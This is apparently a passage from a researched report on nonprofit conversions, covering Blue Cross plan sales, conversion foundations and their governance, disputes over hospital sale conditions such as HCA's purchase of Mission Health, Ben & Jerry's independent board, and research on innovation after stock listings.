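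Dafny's results are hard to reconcile with a general version of this defence. If large Blue plans had already been charging as much as they could, their premiums should not have risen after conversion. But some plans may have changed early because they expected to convert. Lieber cites interviews by Hall and Conover in which industry experts said that plans changed their business practices before their conversions were final, much as microfinance lenders did.

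### Why regulators refused

Kansas's insurance commissioner, Kathleen Sebelius, refused to let Anthem buy the state's Blue plan in 2002. The next year Maryland's commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected CareFirst's $1.3 billion sale to WellPoint, a publicly traded company that had grown out of Blue Cross of California. CareFirst was doing well financially. Its profit had risen 13 percent to $104 million in 2002, according to the preamble to a state law in the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 2003* (2003).

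CareFirst's founding documents committed it to providing insurance at "minimum cost and expense". According to Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003), Larsen's staff reviewed more than 10,000 pages of minutes, reports and other records and found no sign that the board had considered its duty to that mission before deciding to sell. Larsen also rejected the argument that CareFirst needed investors' capital. His advisers at the Blackstone Group, an investment firm, calculated that CareFirst could pay for its needs from its own resources.

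The sale was also poorly run. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), the board invited bids without a formal valuation and treated the two bidders differently. The auction "seemed designed to end in a tie", and CareFirst was relying on the regulator to set the price. According to Lieber, executives stood to receive $120 million from the deal. Maryland law barred officers from profiting from a conversion beyond reasonable pay for their work, and the Administration found that the original pay arrangement "clearly and blatantly" broke that rule. The later retention bonuses broke a separate ban on bonuses.

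CareFirst had drifted from its mission while it was still a nonprofit, so refusing the sale did not restore that mission. Maryland's legislature therefore placed new restrictions on the company. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that Delaware's commissioner was considering whether to end the Delaware plan's affiliation with CareFirst because the restrictions might have broken the agreement between the two insurers.

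In July 2004 Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, refused the conversion of Premera Blue Cross, the state's largest health insurer. Premera hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million and had spent $35 million on its application, according to The Spokesman-Review. Kreidler said Premera had given no meaningful information about why it needed the money. He expected shareholders to push premiums up, particularly in Eastern Washington, where Premera had a large share of the private market. Dafny's later results support that concern.

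The Seattle Times' *State rejects Premera Blue Cross' for-profit plan* (2004) lists two further objections. Premera would not have transferred its full market value to new charitable foundations, and its top executives' pay was already high for the company's financial performance. Kreidler also thought doctors might be paid less, according to Kazel's *Washington Blues plan loses its bid to go for-profit* (2004). Premera argued in court, among other things, that Kreidler should not have applied a market-value test. A three-judge panel unanimously upheld the refusal, according to the Tacoma Daily Index's *Appeals court rejects Premera appeal*.

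Premera was the last Blue plan then seeking to convert. Almost 20 years later, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Louisiana agreed to sell itself to Elevance, formerly Anthem, for $2.5 billion. The Louisiana insurer's leaders argued that it would struggle on its own, but its size and financial strength made this hard to prove. InsuranceNewsNet's *Can Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Louisiana make it alone?* reports that its premiums grew by less than 2.5 percent a year from 2018 to 2022. Such slow growth might have been unsustainable, as the insurer's supporters feared, or it might have meant that a new owner had plenty of room to raise prices. The companies withdrew in February 2024 before the state's insurance commissioner ruled, so there are no official findings to compare with those in Maryland and Washington.

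According to Peterson's *What the Failed Elevance-Louisiana Blue Deal Still Explains About Blues Consolidation* (2026), nonprofit affiliations have since replaced sales to investors as the main way Blue plans combine. Blue plans in North Carolina and New Jersey have also reorganized under holding companies, which gives them more freedom to buy other businesses. Neither change brings in shareholders, but an affiliation that leaves one nonprofit with a larger share of a local market would give that insurer more power to raise premiums if it later converted.

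## What became of the money placed in conversion foundations?

American conversion foundations held almost $40 billion in 2018, and most of them work in a single region or community. The share of a nonprofit's value that reached its foundation ranged from nearly all of it in California to a tiny fraction in Nevada. No study has established whether the foundations' grants improved people's health or made up for services that the converted organizations cut.

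### Why the money has to stay charitable

A nonprofit's directors cannot keep its profits, and they cannot keep its value when it converts. Grantmakers In Health (2021), an association of health foundations, reports that federal law and most state laws require the proceeds to serve a charitable purpose similar to the original one. California also treats the proceeds as compensation to the public for years of tax exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*.

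The requirement of a similar purpose reflects a legal doctrine called cy pres ("as near as possible"). When a charity's purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can redirect its assets to a similar purpose. A fund for polio patients, for example, might pay to treat other childhood diseases. Conversions fit this doctrine awkwardly, because the nonprofit could often have continued operating. Anthem agreed in 1999 to buy New Hampshire's Blue Cross plan for $120 million, and the two companies filed a cy pres petition in the state's probate court. The nonprofit Blue plan in Massachusetts, a rival bidder, told the attorney general that the New Hampshire plan could stay nonprofit by joining it instead. *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets of Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2004), a state-by-state account by the consumer group Community Catalyst, reports that the court still approved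 the arrangements for the money. The resulting foundation had about $83 million in 2000.

A charity has no shareholders to object to a low price, so the state attorney general acts for the public and can sue to recover charitable assets. An insurance commissioner or health department may review other parts of the same deal. Consumer Reports' *Nonprofit Conversion* warns that dividing responsibility this way can leave gaps.

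Some insurers argued that they owed nothing because they had never been charities. Courts rejected this argument in New Jersey and Missouri but accepted it in Texas and Wisconsin. Anthem made the same argument about the mutual insurers it had bought in Kentucky, Ohio and Connecticut. After those states' lawyers investigated or sued, it paid health foundations $45 million in Kentucky, $28 million in Ohio and $41 million in Connecticut. In 1995, Georgia's legislature passed a law that let the state's Blue plan convert without any charitable payment. Community groups sued, and the plan settled by giving about $80 million to a new foundation, according to Consumer Reports (2013).

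### Setting the price

A health insurer may own few buildings, so its accounts can make it look almost worthless. Most of its value lies in the profits that buyers expect from its subscribers, its contracts with doctors and its brand. When several health maintenance organizations (HMOs) converted in the 1980s, they paid charities far less than investors soon thought the companies were worth. Consumers Union and Community Catalyst (1998) collected these figures:

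| HMO | Paid to charity | Later value | Payment as a share of later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $360,000 (1984) | $45.3 million (1985) | 0.8% |
| Foundation Health | $78 million (1984) | $302.5 million (1985) | 26% |
| Family Health Plan | $38.5 million (1984) | $135.6 million (1986) | 28% |

Private foundations must pay out at least 5 percent of their assets a year. An endowment of $45.3 million would have supported almost $2.3 million in annual grants, more than six times what PacifiCare paid in total. The later values are an imperfect guide to a fair price, since the companies may have grown or raised new capital in the meantime. But ordinary growth could hardly have made PacifiCare 126 times more valuable in a year.

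Prices are especially suspect when the buyers are the nonprofit's own managers, who know its prospects best and gain from a low valuation. At Health Net, a large California HMO, 32 managers proposed a buyout for $108 million. They would have paid $1.5 million themselves, and Health Net would have paid the rest over 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. In effect, the charity would have lent the managers most of the price and been repaid by the business it had sold. If the instalments were equal and carried no interest, the offer was worth about half its face value at a 10 percent discount rate.

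Consumers Union objected, and other bidders came forward. When Health Net converted in 1992, the new California Wellness Foundation received about $350 million, more than three times the managers' original offer. The foundation's staff wrote in a Grantmakers In Health article that the sum grew to more than $1 billion after later mergers.

Competition works less well when one bidder has an advantage. Anthem first promised to put at least $100 million from its purchase of Colorado's Blue plan into a foundation, and raised this to $155 million after others showed interest. But the plan had borrowed from Anthem on terms that discouraged better offers. If it accepted a higher bid from another company, it would owe Anthem half the difference between the bids, plus a $6 million fee for abandoning the deal. WellPoint had offered $266 million, which would have made half the difference more than $55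 million. WellPoint withdrew when the plan would not say whether it would enforce these terms.

Deductions can also shrink the endowment after everyone has agreed on a valuation. Maine's insurance regulator accepted that the state's Blue plan was worth $102.5 million in July 1999, but subtracted $18.1 million for losses that year and $3.9 million for the cost of the deal, which left $80.5 million. The plan had meanwhile gained more than 60,000 members as its competitors struggled, and opponents argued that Anthem was getting this growth cheaply.

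Hospital sales attracted less scrutiny. *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how hospitals set sale prices, sought bids and used the proceeds. According to *Public has little input in hospital deals*, 12 of the 14 sales and joint ventures it studied directed the net proceeds to foundations, but residents often did not know the price or even that a sale was coming. A California law that took effect in 1997 addressed both problems by requiring an expert valuation or competitive bidding, and a statement of how the deal would affect local health services, according to Consumer Reports (2013).

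### Who received the value of the Blue Cross plans

State officials had a great deal of influence over how much money charities received and what it paid for.

| State | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California | Over $3.2 billion | Two new health foundations |
| Missouri | Shares worth about $400 million in 2000, plus $13 million in cash | One new health foundation |
| Virginia | $175 million | The state |
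| New York | About $1 billion | 95% for health workers' pay, 5% for a foundation |
| Wisconsin | Shares worth about $250 million at first | Two medical schools, through a foundation |
| Nevada | $1.5 million | A children's health foundation |

In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold 20 percent of it to the public. The regulator approved this without requiring a payment to charity, then changed its mind. Blue Cross offered $100 million. After the regulator hired its own valuation experts, Blue Cross agreed to give up everything it owned, including its remaining 80 percent of WellPoint. A merger that would have funded the new charities fell through. A restructuring announced in 1996 made possible the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, as the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization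 Plan* (1996) reported.

WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, told Governing that "the charitable interests were the beneficiaries of our good performance". He was partly right, since WellPoint grew during the long negotiations, and the $100 million offer might have looked less absurd in 1993. But a charity that owned 80 percent of the company was entitled to its share of that growth, like any other shareholder.

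New York's Empire Blue Cross promised in 1996 to put all of its value into a foundation. A 2002 state law instead assigned 95 percent, over $950 million, to pay rises for health workers. Most of them belonged to a union that had opposed the conversion for years and now supported it. Community Catalyst, which campaigned for independent foundations, called this a political payoff that would use up in three years what the nonprofit had built over generations. At a 5 percent payout, the same money could have funded $47.5 million in grants every year. Better-paid staff might well provide better care, and legislators, unlike foundation trustees, answer to voters. Even so, the law spent the endowment on a recurring cost that employers and the state would have to cover once the money ran out.

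Virginia's plan, Trigon, denied that it had any charitable assets, and regulators did not order a full valuation. The state received no more than 5 percent of what Anthem later paid for the company. That comparison overstates the loss, because Trigon had been a mutual insurer since 1987, so its policyholders also had a claim, and the company had five years to grow between its conversion and the sale. Nevada did worse. Its plan merged into Colorado's just before the Colorado plan applied to convert, and Colorado's insurance commissioner ruled that Nevadans had no right to the combined company's assets.

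### Cash, shares and conflicts of interest

A charity paid in cash receives a fixed amount at the sale, while one paid in shares gains or loses with the company afterward. Missouri's foundation received 15 million shares in RightChoice, the for-profit company that held most of the Blue plan's business. The shares were worth about $27 each in late 2000, and a year later WellPoint agreed to buy RightChoice for $66 a share. The foundation's value rose to about $880 million. In Wisconsin, the value of the shares rose from $250 million to more than $600 million when WellPoint bought that state's insurer. These foundations were lucky to own shares in Blue Cross insurers when larger companies wanted to buy them, and few charities would choose to keep nearly all their endowment in one stock. Maryland's legislature preferred certainty, and in 2002 it required buyers to pay in cash.

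A foundation with a very large stake in a company cannot easily sell it. The Missouri foundation owned 80 percent of RightChoice, and selling those shares quickly on the stock market would have pushed the price down. WellPoint bought the whole company, but a foundation without such a buyer might have to sell in stages over several years and risk a fall in the price.

While it waits, it has the same conflict of interest as Compartamos's nonprofit owners, since it gains when customers pay more. Suppose a foundation owns 80 percent of an insurer, and investors value the insurer at ten times its annual profit. If higher premiums add $1 million to that profit, the insurer's value rises by $10 million and the foundation's stake by $8 million. Paying out 5 percent of the foundation's gain would provide $400,000 a year for grants, while customers would pay an extra $1 million a year. The foundation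 could vote against the increase, but its trustees also have a duty to protect the endowment. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns shares in the AI company it grew out of, faces a similar conflict.

A foundation that sells its shares removes the conflict but gives up any influence over the company. Some foundations would never have had that influence. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of North Carolina proposed to give a foundation its shares but insisted on keeping ultimate control of them. The foundation would have carried the risk of owning the company without being able to direct it. Regulators and consumer groups challenged the arrangement, and the insurer withdrew its plan to convert in 2003.

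### Who controls the foundation

The converted company may also want a say in how the foundation spends its money. Anthem appoints one of the five directors of the Ohio foundation it funded. Politicians have sought influence too. Colorado's governor, Bill Owens, persuaded the new foundation to let him choose directors without a community process. After protests, he accepted a rule limiting him to candidates nominated by a community committee. New Mexico's insurance superintendent helped set up a foundation, appointed himself to its board and became its president.

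Missouri more clearly separated the nomination of board members from their appointment. A 13-member community committee proposed 35 candidates, and the attorney general chose 15 of them. This makes it harder for the company or a single official to fill the board with allies, though it does not guarantee good grants.

Control of the board matters because "a similar charitable purpose" can be interpreted broadly. Congressman Pete Stark complained in 1997 that some foundations had spent hospital money on sports training facilities and flying lessons, according to Health Progress. In Wisconsin, the University of Wisconsin's medical school wanted to spend $65 million of its share on a new building. Local campaigners got legislators and the governor to block the plan, relying on the insurance commissioner's conditions, which reserved 35 percent of the money for public health and barred the schools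 receiving it from spending it on expenses they could fund in other ways.

### How much the foundations have now

A census by Niggel and Brandon, *Health legacy foundations* (2014), found 306 foundations in 43 states, with $26.2 billion in assets in 2010. Grantmakers In Health counted 303 in its 2021 review, with almost $40 billion in assets in 2018. It has since done a 2025 census, but shares the results only with funding partners and paying customers.

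The total overstates how much money came from conversions to investor ownership, because both counts include nonprofits that merged with or sold assets to other nonprofits. The ten largest foundations held $17.7 billion, about 44 percent of the total, while the median foundation had $54.1 million. The California Endowment was the largest, with $3.8 billion. The Missouri Foundation for Health had $1.1 billion, as did North Carolina's Dogwood Health Trust, which received its endowment from a hospital sale in 2019. About 83 percent of the foundations came from hospitals or health systems and 14 percent from health plans, which tended to produce larger endowments.

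Much of the money has lasted. The California Endowment still has more than $3 billion in assets after giving away nearly as much in grants. Only 46 percent of conversion foundations are private foundations, which are bound by the 5 percent payout rule. Slightly more than half are public charities, which have no minimum payout.

### Do the grants replace the lost mission?

*The Role of Healthcare Conversion Foundations in Investing in Population Health* (Balio, Galler and Meit, 2024) uses tax filings from 2011 to 2021 for 51 private foundations created from hospitals or health systems. On average, the foundations gave $20.21 a year in grants for each resident of the counties they served. The median was $7.42, because a few foundations were very large for the population they served. Foundations covering at least one rural county gave $32.97 per resident, compared with $10.09 for those in purely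 metropolitan areas. Grants made up about three-quarters of the foundations' charitable spending, and administration made up the rest.

Balio and colleagues compare these grants with one estimate that nonprofit hospitals spend about $11 per resident directly on improving public health, and conclude that the two are similar in scale. This comparison favours the foundations because it leaves out charity care. Another study they cite estimated that nonprofit hospitals provide an average of $164 per resident in total community benefits, with less than 5 percent going to community health improvement. The foundations' average grants equal about an eighth of the $164.

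Neither figure measures what a community gained or lost from a conversion. The hospital estimates cover all the nonprofit hospitals in an area, while a foundation usually replaces only one. A converted hospital also still provides some free care, and it starts paying taxes. Measuring the gain or loss requires comparing the foundation's grants plus those taxes with the value of the services the hospital cut because it converted.

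On that basis, Wesley Medical Center in Wichita looks like a good case for selling. The $200 million or so that reached the Kansas Health Foundation could support $10 million in grants a year, and Wesley did not lose Medicaid patients as fast as others. The median foundation's $54.1 million would support only about $2.7 million a year, while a 200-bed hospital with average costs in Herpfer's data would spend about $8 million on its emergency room alone. A deep cut in emergency care could easily outweigh the grants. Leaders of the two California foundations called even their combined $3 billion barely a drop in the bucket, as Sullivan reported in the Los Angeles Business Journal.

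The money may also help different people. Nonprofit hospitals spend much of their community benefit budget on patients who cannot pay, while conversion foundations often fund disease prevention or work on the social causes of poor health. The California Endowment, for example, moved from funding services to advocacy and policy change. Prevention could do more good per dollar than hospital treatment, as some selling boards hoped, but it does not help uninsured patients who need hospital care now.

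Almost all the evidence on what the foundations' spending achieved is descriptive. Published studies report successes for individual programmes in areas such as children's health and domestic violence, but the foundations themselves produced some of the evaluations. Balio and colleagues measured only spending and say its effects on health are unknown. A stronger test of whether the money improved health or access to care would compare places where a hospital sale created a large endowment with places where a similar hospital converted but its debts absorbed most of the sale price. The comparison would have to account for differences in community wealth, because hospitals with heavy debts often serve poorer communities.

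## Do the promises attached to a conversion hold?

In the best-documented hospital sales, buyers mostly kept promises that named a building, a sum of money or a date. General promises to maintain services led to long disputes. Some buyers that had met their conditions went bankrupt after the conditions expired. This evidence comes from individual sales, several of them famous because they went badly, so it cannot show how often buyers keep their promises.

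### What buyers promise

Conditions of approval are duties that a regulator or attorney general imposes when approving a conversion, as the attorneys general did with OpenAI in 2025. For hospitals, they usually cover charity care, services and investment, and often require local advisory boards and an independent monitor. Most have an expiry date.

HCA, the chain that bought Wesley Medical Center in 1985, made a long list of such promises when it bought Mission Health in North Carolina for $1.5 billion in 2019. Mission ran an 815-bed hospital in Asheville and five small hospitals in the surrounding counties. The main terms appear in North Carolina Department of Justice's *Key terms before and after Attorney General’s Office negotiations* and in the sale contract:

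| Subject | What HCA promised | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Services at the Asheville hospital | Not to "discontinue the provision" of listed services | 10 years, then until it lacks the qualified staff |
| Services at the small hospitals | Not to discontinue listed services | 10 years |
| Charity care | To keep a policy that helps patients with incomes up to four times the federal poverty line | 10 years, then a lower minimum standard |
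| Buildings | To build a 120-bed psychiatric hospital and replace one small hospital | |
| Community programmes | To spend at least $750,000 a year | From the first to the tenth anniversary |

Josh Stein, then the attorney general, had limited legal power over the sale, but he negotiated much tighter terms for the small hospitals. HCA agreed to maintain their services for ten years instead of five. For one hospital, the original contract had promised only "OB/GYN Services", while the final version listed 12 requirements, including the ability to perform a caesarean within 30 minutes of the decision to operate. HCA also needed the consent of both a local advisory board and the independent monitor to end a service. If it cited a weak economy or a government decision as the reason, it generally had to show two years of substantial, unexpected losses.

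Stein's office did not change the clause on services at the Asheville hospital, which became the subject of the state's lawsuit.

### Who can enforce them

At Mission, Dogwood Health Trust, the conversion foundation that received the $1.5 billion, hires the monitor, reviews the monitor's findings and has the first right to sue HCA. If the attorney general thinks Dogwood has failed to act, he must notify it and wait 40 days before suing on its behalf. Stein obtained the state's right to sue during the negotiations. Without it, the state would have depended on a private foundation to defend the contract.

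Dogwood does not gain when HCA's profits rise, unlike a foundation that holds shares in the converted company. But Dogwood has to pay for oversight with money it could otherwise give away, and it cannot fine HCA. Its lawyer, Rachel Ryan, told Carolina Public Press that the contract's only remedy is "specific performance", which means making HCA do what it promised. If HCA cuts a service to save money and a court orders HCA to restore it four years later, HCA keeps the savings from those years, minus its legal costs.

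Patients and local governments have even less power. Buncombe County, which includes Asheville, said that long waits at Mission's emergency department had at times left the county without an available ambulance. But WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024) reported that a judge refused to let the county join the state's lawsuit. Local governments had more success in a separate case about competition and prices. According to Healthcare Dive, Mission settled that case by agreeing to keep Transylvania Regional Hospital open for three more years, until at least 2032, and to put $1 million into a charity care fund.

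### How Mission's promises ended up in court

Mission was financially sound when it was sold to HCA, unlike most hospitals that convert. Its board feared that it would struggle in the long term as an independent system and chose to sell while it was strong, according to *Lessons Learned from HCA's Purchase of Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina* (Hall, 2025). By late 2023, more than 100 local doctors, including seven former board members and nine former heads of clinical departments, had signed a public letter against HCA's management.

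That December, Stein sued HCA, alleging that it had discontinued emergency, trauma and cancer services. HCA replied that the independent monitor had found it compliant in the latest review (WUNC, 2023). In its annual report for 2023, HCA again said it had kept all its promises and did not mention the lawsuit, according to Mountain Xpress' *HCA hands itself a clean bill of health for Mission sale agreement*.

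A new monitor, Affiliated Monitors, reached a different conclusion about the same year. It found potential violations in three areas (emergency and cancer care, charity care, and Mission's standing with Medicare and Medicaid) and found them in all three again in 2024, according to WUNC's *Latest HCA oversight report highlights outstanding Mission ER, oncology care issues* (2025). The favourable review that HCA cited covered an earlier period, so the hospital may have got worse, or the new monitor may have been stricter.

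The lawsuit depends largely on the words "shall not discontinue". The state argues that HCA must provide the listed services at or above their level before the sale, and that HCA has in effect discontinued a service if it is so poor that patients cannot use it. HCA argues that it only has to avoid eliminating a service altogether.

The N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) shows how the two sides signed terms they understood differently. Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, told HCA during the negotiations that his board's support depended on the belief that "Mission Hospital as we know it will continue as we know it". He wanted the list of services to be a general description, but HCA insisted on a literal list. Paulus conceded, writing that this was "incredibly painful" but that the two sides had to trust each other.

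A lawyer in the attorney general's office had also noticed the problem before the sale, writing to colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels. The lawyer added, "That's not what the APA [purchase agreement] says." The state now says this comment was about the hospital's services as a whole, and that HCA did have to maintain the listed services.

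Whether HCA broke its promise on cancer care depends on what the promise required. By the state's count, oncologists employed by Mission saw 128 new patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023, after an outside group of cancer doctors and the hospital's last employed oncologist had left. That 92 percent fall is strong evidence of a breach if HCA had to maintain the earlier level, but ten patients might be enough if it only had to avoid eliminating the service. HCA similarly argues that it never discontinued complex treatment for adults with blood cancer, because it treated at least four such patients.

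### What the judge decided

On 27 July 2026, Judge Julianna Earp ruled that both sides' readings of "shall not discontinue" were reasonable, so its meaning must be decided at trial. She rejected HCA's narrower argument that "provision" of a service means a hospital making rooms, equipment and staff available to doctors who choose to use them. She held that HCA must actually make the listed services available to patients, and wrote that if HCA had wanted a different result, "it should have said so".

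The contract set a more measurable standard for emergency and trauma care. Services had to be "generally consistent" with the hospital's existing Level II trauma programme, and the American College of Surgeons publishes detailed standards for such programmes. One is that an intensive care nurse should have no more than two patients. Two Mission employees testified that nurses often had three. Mission's former chief nursing officer testified that the hospital exceeded the limit less than four times a month. Earp found that even that frequency could amount to a breach, but that the meaning of "generally consistent" also had to be decided at trial.

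The state lost one claim completely, even though the requirement behind it was clear. The trauma standards require ear, nose and throat surgeons to be available at all times, and the state alleged that Mission did not always have them. HCA conceded that there may have been gaps, but Earp found that the state had not produced evidence of them.

The court had not set a trial date when McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reported the ruling. In October 2026, HCA was disputing that the state had any authority to enforce the agreement, according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026). The ten-year promises expire in January 2029, and the lawsuit has already taken up nearly three of those years.

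It is unclear whether for-profit ownership caused Mission's troubles. HCA attributes the staffing gaps to the pandemic, which also hit nonprofit hospitals, and the case has no comparison hospital.

### Which of HCA's promises held

HCA did complete large building projects, and Hall credits it with management skill that probably helped Mission through the pandemic. HealthLeaders' *HCA's purchase of Mission Health did not lead to lasting improvements* (2025) notes that many of the improvements were ones Mission had already planned or the state had required. The building projects are mildly encouraging for judging the conditions, because anyone can check whether a building exists.

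The charity care promise was harder to monitor, but HCA changed its practices after two years of adverse findings. It joined a state programme that requires hospitals to forgive some medical debt and help low-income patients, and the monitor no longer listed charity care as a concern in its 2025 review. The programme also brought hospitals extra federal money, so HCA had a financial reason to join besides the monitor's pressure. The promise was also easier to meet than one to provide a given amount of free care, because it only required HCA to keep a policy.

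Dogwood also resolved a dispute over surgery at Highlands-Cashiers, one of the small hospitals. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care* describes HCA's closure of an operating room there. After talks with Dogwood and the attorney general's office, HCA extended its commitment to provide surgery at the hospital. The extension did not help patients who needed an operation while the room was closed.

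In the newest dispute, HCA's interpretation of "discontinue" would allow a protected service to treat no patients at all. Mission's rehabilitation programme for injured workers was on the protected list. The lead monitor, Jerry Coyne, told 828newsNOW that it treated nobody after 1 April 2025. HCA said it had lost a contract with an employer and could restart the programme if it found another. The monitor concluded that HCA had "functionally discontinued" the service.

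Coyne said HCA withheld some records from the monitoring team as privileged or proprietary and "just declined" to produce others (Clifford 2026). HCA said it had provided every document the monitor requested. If the contract had required HCA to provide a fixed list of data every quarter, such as patient numbers for each protected service and nurses on each shift, this dispute would have been unnecessary, and the monitor would have seen the drop in cancer patients within months.

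Medicare's regulators can penalize Mission much more severely than the monitor or Dogwood can, because they can stop paying the hospital. They have repeatedly found patients there in "immediate jeopardy", one of their most serious warnings. Mission corrected the problems they identified in 2025 in time to keep its funding, but they issued another such warning in January 2026, the hospital's fourth. The threat of losing funding seems to have led Mission to fix particular failures quickly, but it hasn't prevented new ones.

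Hall's proposals include writing promises about the quality of care into sale agreements, according to Jones. Stein's terms for the small hospitals partly did this by requiring surgery there to be at least as safe and good as at the median of HCA's similar hospitals. An enforcer can measure that, though HCA could lower the standard by letting quality decline across the whole chain.

### What happened when the terms expired

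One of HCA's promises at Mission has already expired. HCA had promised to keep long-term acute care in Asheville for only two years, and it later closed Asheville Specialty Hospital, which provided that care. Residents asked the state whether the closure broke the agreement. *Mission Tries to Retain Beds It Gave up* explains that it did not, because the contract expressly allowed HCA to end the service after two years.

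HCA must keep providing the other services at the Asheville hospital after 2029, but it can then stop a service if it lacks the qualified doctors or clinical staff. Before 2029, a shortage of doctors is not by itself an excuse. The later exception could reward bad management, because a hospital that drives its doctors away could use their absence as a reason to close the service. A doctor whom HCA recruited to rebuild the cancer programme testified that he could not keep the oncologists he hired, partly because of concerns about staffing and patient safety.

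In Massachusetts, the buyer largely kept its promises until they expired. Caritas Christi, a Catholic nonprofit with six hospitals, sold itself in 2010 to Steward, a company set up by the private equity firm Cerberus. The attorney general, Martha Coakley, secured protection for psychiatric and detoxification beds and $400 million of investment. Fierce Healthcare's *AG Coakley Restructures Deal with Steward as Part of Office's Review* also lists a three-year ban on transferring the hospitals and a five-year ban on closing them, subject to conditions. Steward had to pay for $1.5 million of state monitoring over five years.

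According to *Steward Health Lost $14.6M in 2011* (Commins, 2013), Steward ran a total deficit of $56.9 million in 2011 but complied with the conditions. The Massachusetts Attorney General published the last reports under the monitoring agreements, *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015), on 30 December 2015.

The following year, Steward raised more than $1 billion by selling or mortgaging its Massachusetts hospital buildings to a property company, Medical Properties Trust, and took on large rent and interest payments. It expanded into other states and filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. At the end of August it closed two Massachusetts hospitals, one of which, Carney Hospital in Boston, had belonged to Caritas. New operators took over most of the others.

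The state needed a lasting limit on debt and on sales of the buildings. A longer ban on closures would not have been enough, because a bankrupt company may be unable to keep a hospital open whatever it promised. The ban on transfers might have blocked or delayed the property deal, but it had expired about three years earlier. Caritas was financially weak before Steward bought it, and some of its hospitals might have closed sooner without Steward's money.

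Something similar happened in Rhode Island, where the for-profit company Prospect took over two hospitals in 2014. The Rhode Island Attorney General's *AMI Issues Final Report of Compliance in Prospect/CharterCARE joint venture* (2021) announced the last report from the state's monitor, the same firm that now reviews Mission. The monitor found that Prospect had met its commitment to invest, but Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. A monitor who checks whether an owner has spent a promised sum may not notice that the owner is running out of money.

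The largest investment promise was in Detroit, where Vanguard, a for-profit chain, bought the eight-hospital Detroit Medical Center at the start of 2011 and promised to invest $850 million within five years. It also promised to keep the hospitals open and maintain their charity care policy for ten years. The nonprofit that sold the hospitals, renamed Legacy DMC, remained to monitor the deal. Tenet, another chain, took on the promises when it bought Vanguard in 2013. The new owners built a heart hospital and a tower for the children's hospital. But in 2016, inspectors were investigating complaints about dirty and missing surgical instruments, a problem that had begun before the sale. Legacy DMC could not use a promise to spend on buildings to make the owners fix it.

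### A promise with no expiry date

The publicly listed ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to protect its social mission permanently when the consumer goods multinational Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000. The merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the mission and the integrity of the brand. The board's independent members choose their own successors, so Unilever could not simply replace them. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

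The arrangement did not say clearly what should happen when a social decision was also a commercial one. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who continued selling in the territory. The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever in July 2022, but a federal judge refused to block the deal because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December.

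In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by suppressing its statements about Gaza. The board later accused Unilever of removing the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's activism. Unilever disputed the board's account. The board could sue and faced no deadline, but it still relied on an executive whom Unilever could dismiss.

Unilever separated its ice cream business in December 2025 as a listed company, Magnum, which took over Ben & Jerry's. That month, Magnum announced a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors that made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to continue. Magnum was using the limit to remove the person who had led the board's lawsuits against Unilever, although term limits are common at large companies and can keep a self-appointing board from becoming entrenched.

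## What does a stock market listing change, and what does benefit corporation status protect?

After listing, technology companies produced less original research than similar companies that called off their offerings, and lost more of their inventors. Some companies try to protect a social purpose from investor pressure by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. PBC status legally allows directors to put the purpose first, but almost nobody can force them to.

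### What happened to research after companies listed

Companies often list soon after a breakthrough, when their shares will fetch the most, so their research would probably look weaker a few years later even if they had stayed private. To account for this, Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared companies that completed an initial public offering with companies that filed for one and then withdrew.

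Companies may also withdraw for reasons connected with their research. Bernstein therefore used an instrumental variable, the movement of the NASDAQ index in the two months after each company filed. Companies were much more likely to call off the offering if the index fell during that period. A two-month market swing should otherwise have little to do with how a company's inventions over the next five years compare in quality with those of other companies that filed in the same year.

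The study covered nearly 2,000 technology companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. Bernstein measured a patent's quality by dividing the number of later patents that cited it by the average for patents of the same year and technology. A score of 2 means the patent received twice the average number of citations.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 90 percent of companies complete their offerings when the market rises after filing, and 70 percent when it falls. Later patents score 1.00 on average in the rising-market group and 1.08 in the falling-market group. The market changed the decision of only 20 in every 100 companies, so those 20 must account for the whole difference of 0.08. The estimated effect of listing is therefore −0.08 / 0.20, or −0.4.

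Bernstein (2017), in *Innovator's Dilemma*, gives the results for inventors alongside those for patents:

| Outcome in the five years after filing | Effect of listing |
|---|---|
| Number of patents | No change |
| Quality of patents, measured by citations | About −40% |
| Likelihood that an inventor leaves | About +18% |
| Quality of patents by inventors who stayed | −48% |

Patents after a listing also drew on fewer kinds of technology. As a check, Bernstein looked at market swings when companies were not deciding whether to list and found no effect on later patents. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because patent quality at companies that listed had started to fall two years before the offering.

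The estimate is based on companies whose decision to list depended on market conditions, so it is less reliable for a company in such demand among investors that it could list at any time.

### Are listed companies short-sighted?

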